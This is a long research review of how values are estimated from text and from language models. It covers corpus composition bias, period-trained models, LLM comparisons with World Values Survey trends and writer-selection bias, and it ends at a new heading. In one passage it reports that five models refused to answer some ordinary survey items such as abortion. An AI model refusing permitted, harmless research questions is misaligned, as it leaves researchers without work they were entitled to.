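A trend in books can also come from a change in which books a collection contains. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (2015), by Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, shows that scientific texts make up a growing share of Google's collection during the twentieth century. The paper also compares the collection to a library that holds one copy of each book, so a novel that millions of people read counts no more than one that hardly anyone bought.

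A growing share of scientific texts could have a large effect on word frequencies. Suppose moral words make up 1% of general books and 0.2% of scientific ones, and neither figure changes. If science grows from 10% to 30% of the collection, the overall share of moral words falls from 0.92% to 0.76%, a drop of 17%, although no group of authors has become less interested in morality.

This problem makes one result about moral concern harder to interpret. Jetter (2024), in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, counted moral words in about 15 million books in six languages. He subtracted the share of "communal" words, which concern loyalty and authority, from the share of "universal" words, which concern care and fairness. Between the first decade of the 1800s and the 1990s, the difference fell by two to three standard deviations in every language. Jetter concludes that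 this casts doubt on the popular idea that moral concern has been expanding to include all of humanity.

Dilution by scientific texts can't fully explain this result, because it would make both groups of words rarer, and communal words became more common in four of the six languages. But the communal list in the dictionary Jetter used includes "group", "order" and "control", which are common in scientific and technical prose. The growth of such writing could raise the communal count while lowering the other. Jetter found the same decline after removing the three most frequent entries in each language, which makes it less likely that a few words produced it.

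In four of the languages, universal language began to recover in the second half of the twentieth century after a long decline. The WVS started in 1981, so it can test whether values moved in the same direction during part of the recovery, but not during the decline.

Researchers can check whether a trend depends on the mix of books. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) studies changes in linguistic conventions, such as spelling. In American English, 71% of the changes happened before 1900, when science was a smaller part of the collection, and later changes followed the same pattern. Researchers can also use a single genre, as *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) does with English fiction. This excludes scientific texts, but each novel still counts equally, however many people read it.

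A corpus with a balanced mix of genres is the most direct remedy, but such corpora are small. Xie and colleagues also tried the Corpus of Historical American English, which is balanced but about 2,000 times smaller than their Google data. The program distinguished virtues from vices 80% of the time with this corpus's vectors for the 1990s, compared with 90% for Google Books.

### Models trained only on old text

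Word vectors give one score per word and decade, while a language model can answer questions that nobody in the period wrote down. But an ordinary model has also learned from later texts, and Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. For example, a model trained on texts about the Second World War may describe the mood of 1938 as more fearful than it was.

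Göttlich and colleagues train each model in their Ranke-4B family only on text from before a chosen date. They hope that such models will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs back in time. They write that these models reproduce the beliefs and moral judgements of a period more reliably, but they give no figures to support this.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether researchers could avoid the expense of training a new model. They had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose dated most of the results to the twenty-first century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period writing. GPT-1914, a small model they trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the period closely.

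A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on old books also passed the dating program's check, but it fooled people less often. Expert readers shown four passages picked the authentic one 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time.

Commercial models have since become much better at period style. On the *Chronologic* benchmark, the style of GPT-6 Astra's answers was on average within about four years of the requested date. The answers of Talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on English text from before 1930, sounded about 13 years too recent. When asked for a short passage suited to a particular writer or character, GPT-6 Astra scored 71 and Talkie 33, on a scale where authentic answers average 90.

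Training on old text still has a clear benefit when researchers look at a model's probabilities instead of its written answers. Talkie's developers also trained a model of the same design on modern web pages. They tested whether each model gave an authentic passage a higher probability than several alternatives. Talkie-1930 did so 25% of the time and the web version 14%. The two models differ mainly in their training text, so this is good evidence that the text matters.

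*Chronologic* describes how researchers could use such probabilities to study changing manners. They would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how its probability changes when the prompt names a different year, country or genre. The result would be close to a historical value estimate, but no model in the benchmark scored high enough to provide a firm basis for one.

In their written answers, commercial models tend to exaggerate how much the past differed from the present, for instance by making female characters too pious. This matters more for values than for style. A researcher who compared such a model's account of 1880 with a modern survey would overestimate how much religion had declined.

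### What can stand in for a survey

No cross-national survey of values covers the years these models describe, so researchers have to use partial substitutes. The closest are national opinion polls, which began only in the mid-1930s. For *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues turned old poll questions into unfinished sentences. One was about a married woman who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household. They had Talkie-1930 complete each one with a moral verdict and a reason.

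Eight of the sentences came from questions that Gallup first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969. Talkie's usual answer agreed with the majority in the oldest available poll on five of them. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time. The polls were taken after Talkie's training text ends, some by decades, so a disagreement could mean that opinion had changed. Yakura and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as a check on the model's voice, not as a test against opinion in 1930.

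People may still take what such a model writes as evidence about the past. In the same study, 121 people rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. After they interacted with Talkie, their average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. No survey from the period can show whether their ratings became more or less accurate.

Other substitutes test narrower claims. Period writing that developers kept out of training can show whether a model predicts what people wrote. This test belongs on the textual or discursive rungs of Poibeau's validity ladder. Censuses, court records and votes show what people did. The oldest respondents in early surveys provide some information about earlier generations, since a person aged 70 in 1981 was born around 1911, but their views may have changed since their youth.

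Yakura and colleagues also suggest training a series of models with cut-off dates from 1900 to 2000. The last models would overlap in time with the WVS, so researchers could check them against its results.

### Four models and 40 countries since 1999

For recent decades, researchers can compare a model directly with repeated surveys. In September 2026, Daryani and colleagues did this for 40 countries, using the fourth to seventh waves of the WVS, which cover interviews from about 1999 to 2023. They distinguish snapshot alignment (agreement with a country's most recent survey) from change alignment (agreement with the change that surveys recorded).

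Researchers gave four models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and asked them to write out the distribution of answers. One version of the prompt mentioned only "a population of adults", another named a country, and a third named a country and the year of a survey, such as Argentina in 2017. The researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the results.

To place surveys and models on the same map, Daryani and colleagues standardised the answers to each question and took a simple average for each axis. This differs from the usual calculation of the map, but it treats people and models alike. On the resulting scale, the average country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. The main results were:

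| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average lag in years | Share of change captured | Timing signal | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 0.56 | 0.123 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 0.45 | 0.085 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 0.58 | 0.049 | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 0.68 | 0.003 | 0 |

The distances and lags come from prompts that named only the country, and the last three columns from prompts that also named the year. The share of change is the median for the ten countries that moved in a clear direction.

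The distances show that the models have information about where countries stand. When no country was named, their answers were 0.49 to 0.62 from the latest survey, and placing every country at the centre of the map would give an average error of 0.40. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five worst results were for countries in East and Southeast Asia. Most of their languages have plenty of online text, so a shortage of data may not explain the errors.

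The models' estimates for a single country can differ widely. Gemini's estimate for Egypt was 0.12 away from the country's survey position, and Qwen's was 0.48 away. The survey position is incomplete because it lacks the questions on God, abortion and homosexuality.

An old survey would often be closer to a country's current values than a model's estimate. At least 12 of the 40 countries changed by less than 0.15 per decade. Survey waves are usually five to seven years apart, so the previous survey of such a country would typically be within about 0.1 of the latest one, which is less than the average error of even the best model.

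### Are the models several years behind?

Daryani and colleagues also examined which period a model's answers resemble when the prompt doesn't mention a year. They left out the four countries that barely changed and found the survey wave closest to the model's answer for each of the others. On average, that wave was 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. Averaged over all 36 countries, every model's answers fitted the latest wave best, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' earlier finding for a few countries.

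The lag is weaker evidence of outdated answers than it appears, because it can't be negative. The lag is zero when a model's answer is closest to the latest survey wave, and any error that moves the answer closer to an older wave makes the lag positive. A model with current information and some random error would therefore also seem to be behind.

Random guessing gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Of the 36 countries, 22 have three waves and 14 have four. A random pick would be one wave behind on average in the first group and 1.5 waves behind in the second, or 1.19 overall. Claude was 0.97 waves behind (95% interval 0.69 to 1.25), which is statistically compatible with random choice. Gemini and Qwen were clearly better than random, at 0.67 and 0.69, and both had a median lag of zero.

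Claude's answers were also almost equally far from the latest survey wave (0.180) and the one before it (0.184), and its errors are too large to tell which wave it resembles more. A better test would measure whether a model's errors are more often in the direction of a country's earlier values than in the direction the country was moving.

Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly changed the models' accuracy. This is unsurprising, since a question about Argentina in 2017 and one about Argentina today call for similar answers. But it means a researcher can't correct a model's errors just by stating the date.

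### How far the models' answers move

Daryani and colleagues compared the change between each country's first and last surveys with the change in the model's answers for the same two years. In 83% to 92% of countries, the model's answers moved in broadly the right direction, meaning within 90 degrees of the direction in the surveys. A random direction would pass this test half the time. But most countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could do well by applying that trend everywhere.

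In the ten countries with a clear direction of change, including the Netherlands, Germany and Brazil, the models captured between 45% and 68% of the change. In the four countries that barely moved, the models' answers changed more than the surveys did, with a median movement of between 0.113 and 0.170, compared with 0.097 in the surveys.

Both errors could have the same cause. A model that estimated a similar, moderate change for every country would underestimate large changes and overestimate small ones. The choice of countries adds to the effect, because the researchers selected both groups by their survey results. If survey errors exaggerated a country's change, it was more likely to be placed among the clear movers, and even an accurate model would then seem to underestimate the change.

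Across all 36 countries that moved, the shortfall was smaller. The models' answers moved about 61% to 90% of the true distance, and the difference from 100% was not statistically significant for Gemini and Qwen. Results varied widely by country and model, and in a quarter of these combinations the answers moved at least 23% too far.

### Testing whether the timing is right

A model that applied the worldwide trend to every country would get the general direction right without any information about when a particular country changed. Daryani and colleagues used a permutation test to separate general direction from timing. They treated each path as a series of steps from one survey to the next and compared the model's step with the country's step over the same period. They scored each match by the cosine of the angle between the two steps, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle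 and −1 for opposite directions. They then shuffled the model's steps across periods and measured the match again.

Suppose a country first moves straight towards self-expression (0 degrees) and then straight towards secular values (90 degrees). The model's steps point to 20 and 60 degrees. In the right order, the angles between the steps are 20 and 30 degrees, and the average cosine is 0.90. In the wrong order, they are 60 and 70 degrees, and the average is 0.42. The timing signal is the score for the right order minus the average over all possible orders:

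timing signal = 0.90 − (0.90 + 0.42) ÷ 2 = 0.24

If a model's two steps pointed in the same direction, its score would be the same in either order, so its timing signal would be zero.

In the study, Gemini's average match with the surveys was 0.404 in the right order and 0.281 after shuffling. Most of its agreement therefore didn't depend on timing, but the difference of 0.123, its timing signal, was statistically significant. Claude's signal of 0.085 was barely significant, and GPT's and Qwen's were not significant. Qwen's answers changed the most but had no timing signal, so larger changes don't mean a model has better information about history.

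The test has little power for most countries because they have only three surveys, which give two steps that shuffling can only swap. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, where six orders are possible, the signals were stronger (0.204 for Gemini, 0.158 for Claude and 0.101 for GPT) and all three were significant. Without the nine countries with incomplete questions, only Gemini's signal remained significant. The evidence that Gemini has some information about timing is fairly consistent, while for Claude and GPT it depends on which countries are included.

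The test also detects only the timing of changes in direction, because the cosine ignores the length of a step. If a country moved in a straight line, slowly at first and then quickly, swapping the steps would make no difference, so even a model that reproduced the acceleration exactly would get a signal of zero. In the example above, a perfect model would get a signal of only 0.5. The highest possible signal depends on how sharply each country's path bends, so a signal of 0.12 could be more impressive than it looks.

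### Countries that turned back

Reversals are a harder test because a model can't reproduce them by continuing the general trend. The surveys show reversals in India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Daryani and colleagues counted a reversal as reproduced if the model's path turned by at least 120 degrees at the same survey wave and covered at least half the true distance around the turn.

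Of the 24 paths, one from each of four models for each of six countries, seven turned sharply enough, and four of those also moved far enough to count as successes: Claude's and GPT's for Japan, GPT's for Indonesia, and Gemini's for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned 150 degrees, close to the true 146, but covered only 19% of the distance.

Even the seven sharp turns are weak evidence of historical information. If a model's steps pointed in random directions, a third of its turns would be 120 degrees or more, which would give eight out of 24. This comparison is rough because the models' steps mostly follow the worldwide trend, but it suggests that a few correct turns could easily be luck.

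The list of reversals is also somewhat uncertain. Daryani and colleagues counted a country as stable if its path was shorter than 0.13 per decade, and Japan's was 0.147. With a threshold of 0.16, which they tried as a check, Japan would count as stable, and two of the four successes would disappear. The Netherlands, at 0.131, would no longer count as having a clear direction. The surveys also leave the shape of the path unclear for half the sample.

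These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but they don't explain why the models did so much better on position than on change. The models even had an advantage, since the results of all four waves were available online and may have been in their training data. The study also can't show that the information is missing from the models, since a different prompt, such as one asking a model to recall a country's history before answering, might elicit more of it.

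### Why a good match in one year does not validate a trend

The error in an estimated change depends on two errors:

error in change = error in later year − error in earlier year

Comparing a model's estimates with a single survey tests their accuracy for that year, but not whether they track change. Between Pew's two surveys, for example, Kenyans' disapproval of divorce fell from 59% to 30%. A model that estimated 30% for both years would match the newer survey perfectly and miss the entire change. Estimates of 74% and 45% would be 15 points too high in both years but would capture the 29-point fall exactly.

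Estimating countries' positions in a single year is also easier than estimating change, because countries differ from one another much more than they change. An error of 0.15 on the map is small compared with the 0.40 that separates the average country from the centre, but larger than the 0.13 per decade that counts as real movement. If a model's errors in two years were unrelated and each about 0.15, the typical error in the change would be 0.15 × √2, or about 0.21. Errors for the same country are probably similar in both years and partly cancel out, but researchers can only find out by testing both years.

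The same applies to estimates from writing, such as Xie and colleagues' curves, which cover two centuries but face a survey only once.

The eighth wave of the WVS will make such tests stronger. A country that now has three surveys will have four, which raises the number of possible orders in the permutation test from two to six. For a country that now has four surveys, the number will rise from six to 24. The obvious baseline is a forecast that every country keeps drifting in the worldwide direction at the average speed. Models that can't beat this forecast add nothing to what the older surveys show about change.

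## Who writes the text and who answers the survey

A language model could learn perfectly from everything written in and about Egypt and still misjudge Egyptian opinion, because the people who wrote it are not a representative sample of Egyptians. Survey organisers try to give every adult a known chance of being interviewed, but people decide for themselves whether to write, and others then decide which texts enter a corpus or a model's training data.

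### From residents to raters

People who aren't online are the first group missing from the text. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet, or 76% of the world's population. The share is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones. Worldwide, 82% of urban residents are online, compared with 63% of rural residents, as are 86% of people aged 15 to 24, compared with 74% of everyone else. The difference between men (79%) and women (74%) is smaller. Lack of internet access therefore excludes about two-thirds of people in low-income countries, while in high-income countries almost anyone could write something that reaches a corpus, so most of the selection happens later.

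Most people who are online write little in public. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of all tweets by American adults. Women are a small minority of Wikipedia's editors, although the gender gap in internet use is far smaller. Averaging each person's posts before averaging across people limits the influence of prolific writers, but it still leaves out people who post nothing.

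One way around this is to use traces that people leave without writing. *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries* (Vieira, Lohmann and colleagues, 2022) compares 16 countries by the foods and drinks that interest their Facebook users. Facebook infers these interests partly from what people like or share, so the data include many users who rarely post. But Facebook doesn't explain the inference in detail, its users differ from the general population in age and sex, and a taste for a particular dish is weak evidence of whether someone accepts divorce.

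Collectors then keep only some of what people post. Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages is a standard source of training text, acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English. W3Techs (2026), which tracks the technologies that websites use, finds English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it can identify, followed by Spanish on 6.1% and German on 6.0%. W3Techs counts sites, so a small blog weighs as much as a national newspaper, while Common Crawl counts pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis of a 2026 crawl, lists Gujarati at 0.0127% of pages. Gujarati's roughly 65 million native speakers are about 0.8% of humanity, some 60 times the language's share of those pages. Many of them may write in English or Hindi instead, and their texts would then count towards those languages.

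Developers select text again when they prepare data for each stage of training. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) measured how much of the data at each stage is explicitly about culture. The share is highest in the general text used for pretraining, lower in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, lower still in the data for alignment, and lowest in the data used to train reasoning. Much of the remaining cultural content is facts or general references, which probably help a model more with trivia about a country than with predicting what its people prefer.

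The last people in the chain write the example answers and rate the model's replies during post-training. Companies publish little about who they are. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI acknowledges that most of its alignment data was in English and that it designed its safety measures mostly from an American point of view (quoted in Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*). A model can also do the rating, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, a widely used alignment dataset.

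### Reweighting the writers

Suppose graduates make up 30% of a country's adults and average 0.4 on an issue, on a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). Everyone else averages −0.4. A survey without errors would find

0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.4) = −0.16

If graduates write 80% of the text, a program that reads every text correctly will find

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.24

The population leans against the practice and its writing leans in favour, although everybody has been honest and the program has made no mistakes.

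A researcher who knows who wrote what can correct this by giving each group a weight:

weight = share of the population ÷ share of the text

Graduates get 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375 and everyone else gets 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted average is

0.8 × 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 3.5 × (−0.4) = −0.16

which is the survey figure again. The correction costs precision, because it relies heavily on the few non-graduates who write. With 1,000 writers who each contribute equally, the weighted average is about as precise as one from a random sample of 390.

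The mix of writers varies between countries, so a ranking of countries can be wrong without weights. An unweighted ranking might be correct if graduates were overrepresented to the same extent everywhere. But in a second country with the same opinions, where graduates write only half the text, the unweighted estimate is 0. The two countries would then appear to be 0.24 apart, although a survey would find no difference.

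One of the two assumptions behind reweighting is that the writers in each group resemble the non-writers in that group. Suppose the non-graduates who write are unusually liberal and average −0.1, while all non-graduates average −0.4. The weighted estimate becomes 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × (−0.1) = 0.05, which is still positive although the true average is negative. Survey organisers make a similar assumption when they use weights to correct for people who refuse an interview, but fewer people are usually missing from their data.

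This assumption is most likely to fail when people's opinions affect whether they write. Suppose 40% of a population find homosexuality justifiable, but only 5% of them post about it, while 20% of the opponents do. Out of 1,000 people, 20 supporters and 120 opponents post, so supporters make up 14% of the writers. If the same percentages hold among graduates and non-graduates, weighting by education leaves the estimate at 14%.

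The other assumption is that people write what they would tell an interviewer. If everyone's public writing is 0.2 more approving than their survey answers, the weighted estimate in the first example rises from −0.16 to 0.04, and changing the weights cannot correct this because every group has the same error.

Even if both assumptions hold, researchers often don't know a writer's education, age or country, and weighting can't represent a group that has written nothing. With a language model, the texts are already mixed together. A researcher can ask the model about graduates and non-graduates separately and combine the answers in the right proportions, but what it has learned about non-graduates may come largely from graduates writing about them.

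### Public writing and private answers

The second assumption matters because people write online and answer surveys under different conditions. Online writers choose their subject and address readers who may praise, mock or report them, while survey respondents answer questions that someone else chose, usually with a promise of confidentiality.

Surveys can include people who would never write about divorce, as long as they agree to an interview. Their answers count as much as a columnist's, and everyone answers the same question. When people don't mention a value in writing, it is hard to tell whether they don't care about it or everyone they know takes it for granted. Survey respondents also have less reason than writers to perform for an audience, although an interviewer is still listening and some people hide unpopular views from surveys too.

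Text has the advantage of showing what people raise without prompting. People asked about euthanasia in a survey will usually give a number even if they have never thought about it before, and that number counts as much as the considered opinion of a nurse who cares for dying patients. Text can also include reasons and conditions. Someone who answers 5 on the WVS scale might mean "only if there are no children", and would say so in a letter to an advice column. Vieira and colleagues add that question order and a tendency to agree with whatever the interviewer suggests can influence survey answers. They also object that respondents give socially acceptable answers, but this applies at least as much to public posts.

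Whether surveys or texts are better evidence depends on what "values" means. Surveys are better for estimating a population's average opinion, because they include people who don't write. Public writing may be better evidence of a moral norm. Someone deciding whether to defend divorce in front of the neighbours needs to know what the neighbours say openly, much more than the average of their confidential answers.

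A disagreement between text and survey estimates can therefore be informative. If 40% of respondents accept homosexuality but only 14% of writers do, supporters may be keeping quiet, which neither figure would show alone. Researchers would first have to rule out other explanations, such as an age difference between writers and respondents. The best test would compare people's public posts with their confidential survey answers. Chen and Ye's comparison of writing with questionnaires doesn't isolate the effect of writing publicly, because participants wrote at the researchers' request and not for the public.

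### One language, several countries

Researchers often sort texts by language because a program can detect the language of a page far more easily than the nationality of its author. This works fairly well for Japanese but badly for English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that models mostly produce American English when the prompt doesn't specify a variety. Asking for British English shifted the output but did not always remove the American default, which was generally stronger in formal answers than in conversational ones. The finding concerns spelling and vocabulary rather than values, but it suggests that texts from Britain, Kenya or India influence a model's English less than American texts do.

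The language of a prompt only partly indicates which country a model's answer will be about. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages, such as what values shape family life, and told the models to choose a place themselves. They then used another model to identify the countries in each answer. Depending on the model, 43% to 78% of answers concerned a country where the language of the prompt is official. The figure was 31% for English and 83% for Assamese, which is spoken mainly in north-eastern India. It was 66% for Spanish, but that counts answers about Spain and Mexico alike.

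Translation doesn't remove this effect. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) translated models' answers from other languages into English and asked another model to identify the cultural context. The second model usually picked the context associated with the original language.

To separate the effects of language and country, a study needs several countries that share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* covers Egypt, Jordan and Morocco for Arabic; Britain, Kenya and the United States for English; and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico for Spanish. If a model's answers differ between Egypt and Morocco when both prompts are in Arabic, language can't be the reason.

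Kazemi and colleagues took the opposite approach and mostly avoided shared languages, choosing ones spoken largely in one surveyed country, such as Amharic, Burmese and Shona. They also compared the models with people interviewed in each language, not with the country as a whole. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it means the Hausa result covers only Nigerians interviewed in Hausa.

### What outsiders write about a country

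Much of the text about a country comes from people who don't live there, and some of it is excellent evidence of public opinion. Pew's reports on Kenya, for example, are written by outsiders but draw on interviews with Kenyans who may never have posted anything online. For a country where few people are online, such reports may be the best evidence of public opinion in a model's training data.

But outsiders tend to write about whatever they find unusual or newsworthy. When Fernandez de Landa and colleagues set aside countries where the prompt's language is official, Japan appeared most often, or tied for most often, in the answers of six of the eight models. Greece stood out in answers about beliefs and France in answers about history. These patterns resemble countries' international reputations more than their populations. India, with over ten times as many people as Japan, appeared much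 less often.

Outsiders' writing may especially influence a model's responses to prompts that name a country, such as Ramezani and Xu's sentences beginning "In Egypt". Egyptians writing for other Egyptians have little reason to name the country, so a model has probably learned what follows such phrases largely from travel guides, encyclopaedias and foreign news. If foreign reporters cover divorce in Egypt mainly when it causes a scandal, the model's estimate of Egyptian attitudes to divorce may be too negative, even if its training data also includes plenty of more relaxed discussion by Egyptians.

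A corpus estimate has a similar problem when researchers select texts by topic instead of by author. English articles that mention Egypt and divorce could come from a Cairo newspaper, an American university or an advocacy group in London, and a program that scores them together doesn't measure the values of any one population.

### Does more online text make models more accurate?

If a shortage of text causes errors, models should be less accurate for languages with a smaller presence online. Kazemi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, using 94 WVS questions and 21 pairs of country and language. Each model answered in the local language as if it were a citizen of the country. The share of websites in a language accounted for 72% of the variation in GPT-4-turbo's accuracy and 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's. The error rate for the languages with the least online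 text was more than five times the rate for those with the most.

The definition of an error makes these figures less reliable. An answer counted as wrong if it missed the survey average by at least half that average. On a 10-point question, a model could therefore miss an average of 8 by 3.9 points and be counted as right, but miss an average of 1.6 by 0.8 and be counted as wrong. Even if the model were equally accurate everywhere, it would be marked wrong more often for countries whose people condemn most of the actions on the WVS list. If those countries also tend to have languages with little online text, part of the relationship comes from the scoring rule.

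Kazemi and colleagues left out Mandarin. Its error rate was unusually high, and the Chinese survey lacked 18 of the questions. Mandarin has plenty of online text, so including it would probably have weakened the relationship. GPT-4o's lower figure is only partly encouraging. The gap narrowed partly because the model improved in some languages, but also because its error rate rose for others with a lot of text, especially American English.

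The amount of text is still a plausible cause, though it is hard to separate from a country's wealth. A better way to check would be to add text and see whether accuracy improves. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) looked at AceGPT-7B, a model further trained on Arabic text. The model's answers didn't produce a usable position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, and even a more generous treatment of them showed no movement towards Arab values. The paper concludes that the Western lean of language models may have more to do with the ten-question English test than with the training data.

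The AceGPT-7B results show that a developer can't assume that training on a language will reproduce its speakers' values. The additional text may come from a narrow group of writers, or it may improve the model's grammar without changing how it answers questions about values. The results don't establish that Arabic text has no effect, because AceGPT-7B is small and couldn't complete the test properly.

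### American answers from Chinese models

Flaws in the ten-question test can't fully explain the Western lean, because the lean also appears with other questions. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones with thousands of people in the two countries. It used the moral foundations questionnaire and the 19 WVS justifiability items, in both English and Chinese. All 20 models answered more like the American participants than the Chinese ones.

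Haslett and colleagues standardised each person's and each model's ratings so that a habit of choosing high or low numbers wouldn't matter. They measured the similarity of the two sets of ratings, with 1 for an identical pattern and 0 for no relationship. On the WVS items, the models' average similarity was 0.30 higher with Americans than with Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China than for American models. Matching the prompt's language to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by about 0.04, and so did telling the model it had that nationality.

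A few questions account for much of the gap. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans and the models did. They were also more accepting of parents beating children and of people claiming government benefits they weren't entitled to. The main difference on the moral foundations questionnaire was that Americans and the models rated statements about care more highly than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings.

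The WVS result is more convincing. On the moral foundations questionnaire, the average of the Chinese participants' ratings was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, so some of the models' lean towards Americans came from how varied the Chinese answers were, though the models' lean was much larger. The WVS comparison is weaker in another way, because five models refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion, and had to be left out of the main analysis.

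Haslett and colleagues suggest several possible causes but didn't test them. About half of online text is in English. Chinese companies may have trained their models partly on the output of American ones, which would pass on the American models' tendencies. Post-training also usually rewards harmless answers, which could explain high ratings for care and disapproval of corporal punishment. All three causes could operate at once, and English text and post-training would affect Chinese models even if they weren't trained on the output of American ones.

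### What post-training changes

Comparing a model before and after post-training helps to separate the influence of the original text from that of later choices. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues did this for their questions about places, using English prompts. They measured how evenly the answers were spread across countries, with 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if every answer named the same country. The OLMo models are especially useful because their developers publish a version from each stage:

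| Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

The largest change came during supervised fine-tuning, when answers became concentrated on the United States and Japan. Later training reversed little of this. Answers from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral models were also spread less evenly across countries after post-training, while one of two Google models barely changed. Most of the models named more countries after post-training, but mentioned many of them rarely.

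This is fairly good evidence that post-training changes which places a model mentions first. It is weaker evidence about values, since a model can mention Japan often and still answer moral questions as an American would. The comparison is also imperfect. Models with only pretraining can't reliably follow instructions, so Fernandez de Landa and colleagues gave them sentences to complete instead of questions to answer, which may have affected the spread.

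Post-training can also make a model favour a particular country. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) presented seven pairs of models with scenarios such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of the answers, and checked that a model's preference reversed when they asked which country had acted less justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards.

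Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from their makers' home country, with all three Western models moving against China. Chance would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, so the general pattern is much less certain than the change in Qwen. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the earlier versions may have had preferences that a forced choice between two letters didn't reveal.

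A larger version of Qwen 2.5 was among the models that answered Haslett and colleagues' questions more like Americans. A model can evidently support a country in a dispute without matching its people's moral opinions. A company can train its model to take the national side on territorial questions without changing the model's answers about divorce or casual sex.

Similar caution applies to political opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study by David Rozado in which most chatbots leaned left on political questionnaires, while versions without post-training were comparatively neutral. Some of that neutrality could come from models that don't understand the task, because random answers average out near the middle. Post-training may add a political lean, but it also makes an existing one easier to measure.

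Post-training pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined situations where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. After instruction tuning, Llama shifted towards favouring the preference and Qwen moved slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and Mistral shifted towards following the norm. The effect depends on what developers reward, and rewarding helpfulness to the user may favour different values from rewarding respectfulness.

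Post-training may change only a model's default answer, or it may also reduce the model's ability to represent other people. If only the default changes, a researcher can get a different answer by naming a country. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) tests the two effects separately, using versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 trained towards one end of a cultural value. It measures their default answers and how well they can take the opposite view when told to. The paper reports that the defaults collapsed towards one perspective and that the models lost the ability to adopt others. The second effect would be much worse for estimating a country's values, because better prompts might not recover the missing view. The loss may be smaller in commercial models, because their post-training combines many aims, while the experiment deliberately pushed each model in one direction.

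### Text written by AI

People now publish a lot of text written by language models, which adds another step between a population's opinions and the text used to estimate them. Suppose human writing about an issue averages 0.6 in one country and −0.2 in another, while AI-written text averages 0.4 in both. If half of the text in each country comes from AI, the estimates become 0.5 and 0.1. The difference between the countries shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, although nobody's opinion has changed.

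The order of countries can also change if some use AI more than others. Suppose human writing averages 0 in one country and −0.1 in another, and AI writes 10% of the text in the first and 50% in the second. If AI text again averages 0.4, the estimates are 0.04 and 0.15, so the less approving country appears more approving.

A person who publishes AI-written text may have read it carefully and agreed with every word, in which case it expresses their opinion. Or they may have asked for a product description or an essay and accepted whatever values it expressed. Scoring the text can't distinguish these cases, and publishers rarely disclose how much of a web page a model wrote.

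For earlier decades, researchers can avoid AI-written text by using only text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. They can't do this for the eighth wave of the WVS, whose interviews all took place later. For that wave, they will need writing of known origin, such as texts that respondents write under supervision, to find out whether a smaller difference between countries reflects converging opinions or the spread of AI-written text.

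## What this means for choosing whose values an AI system should follow

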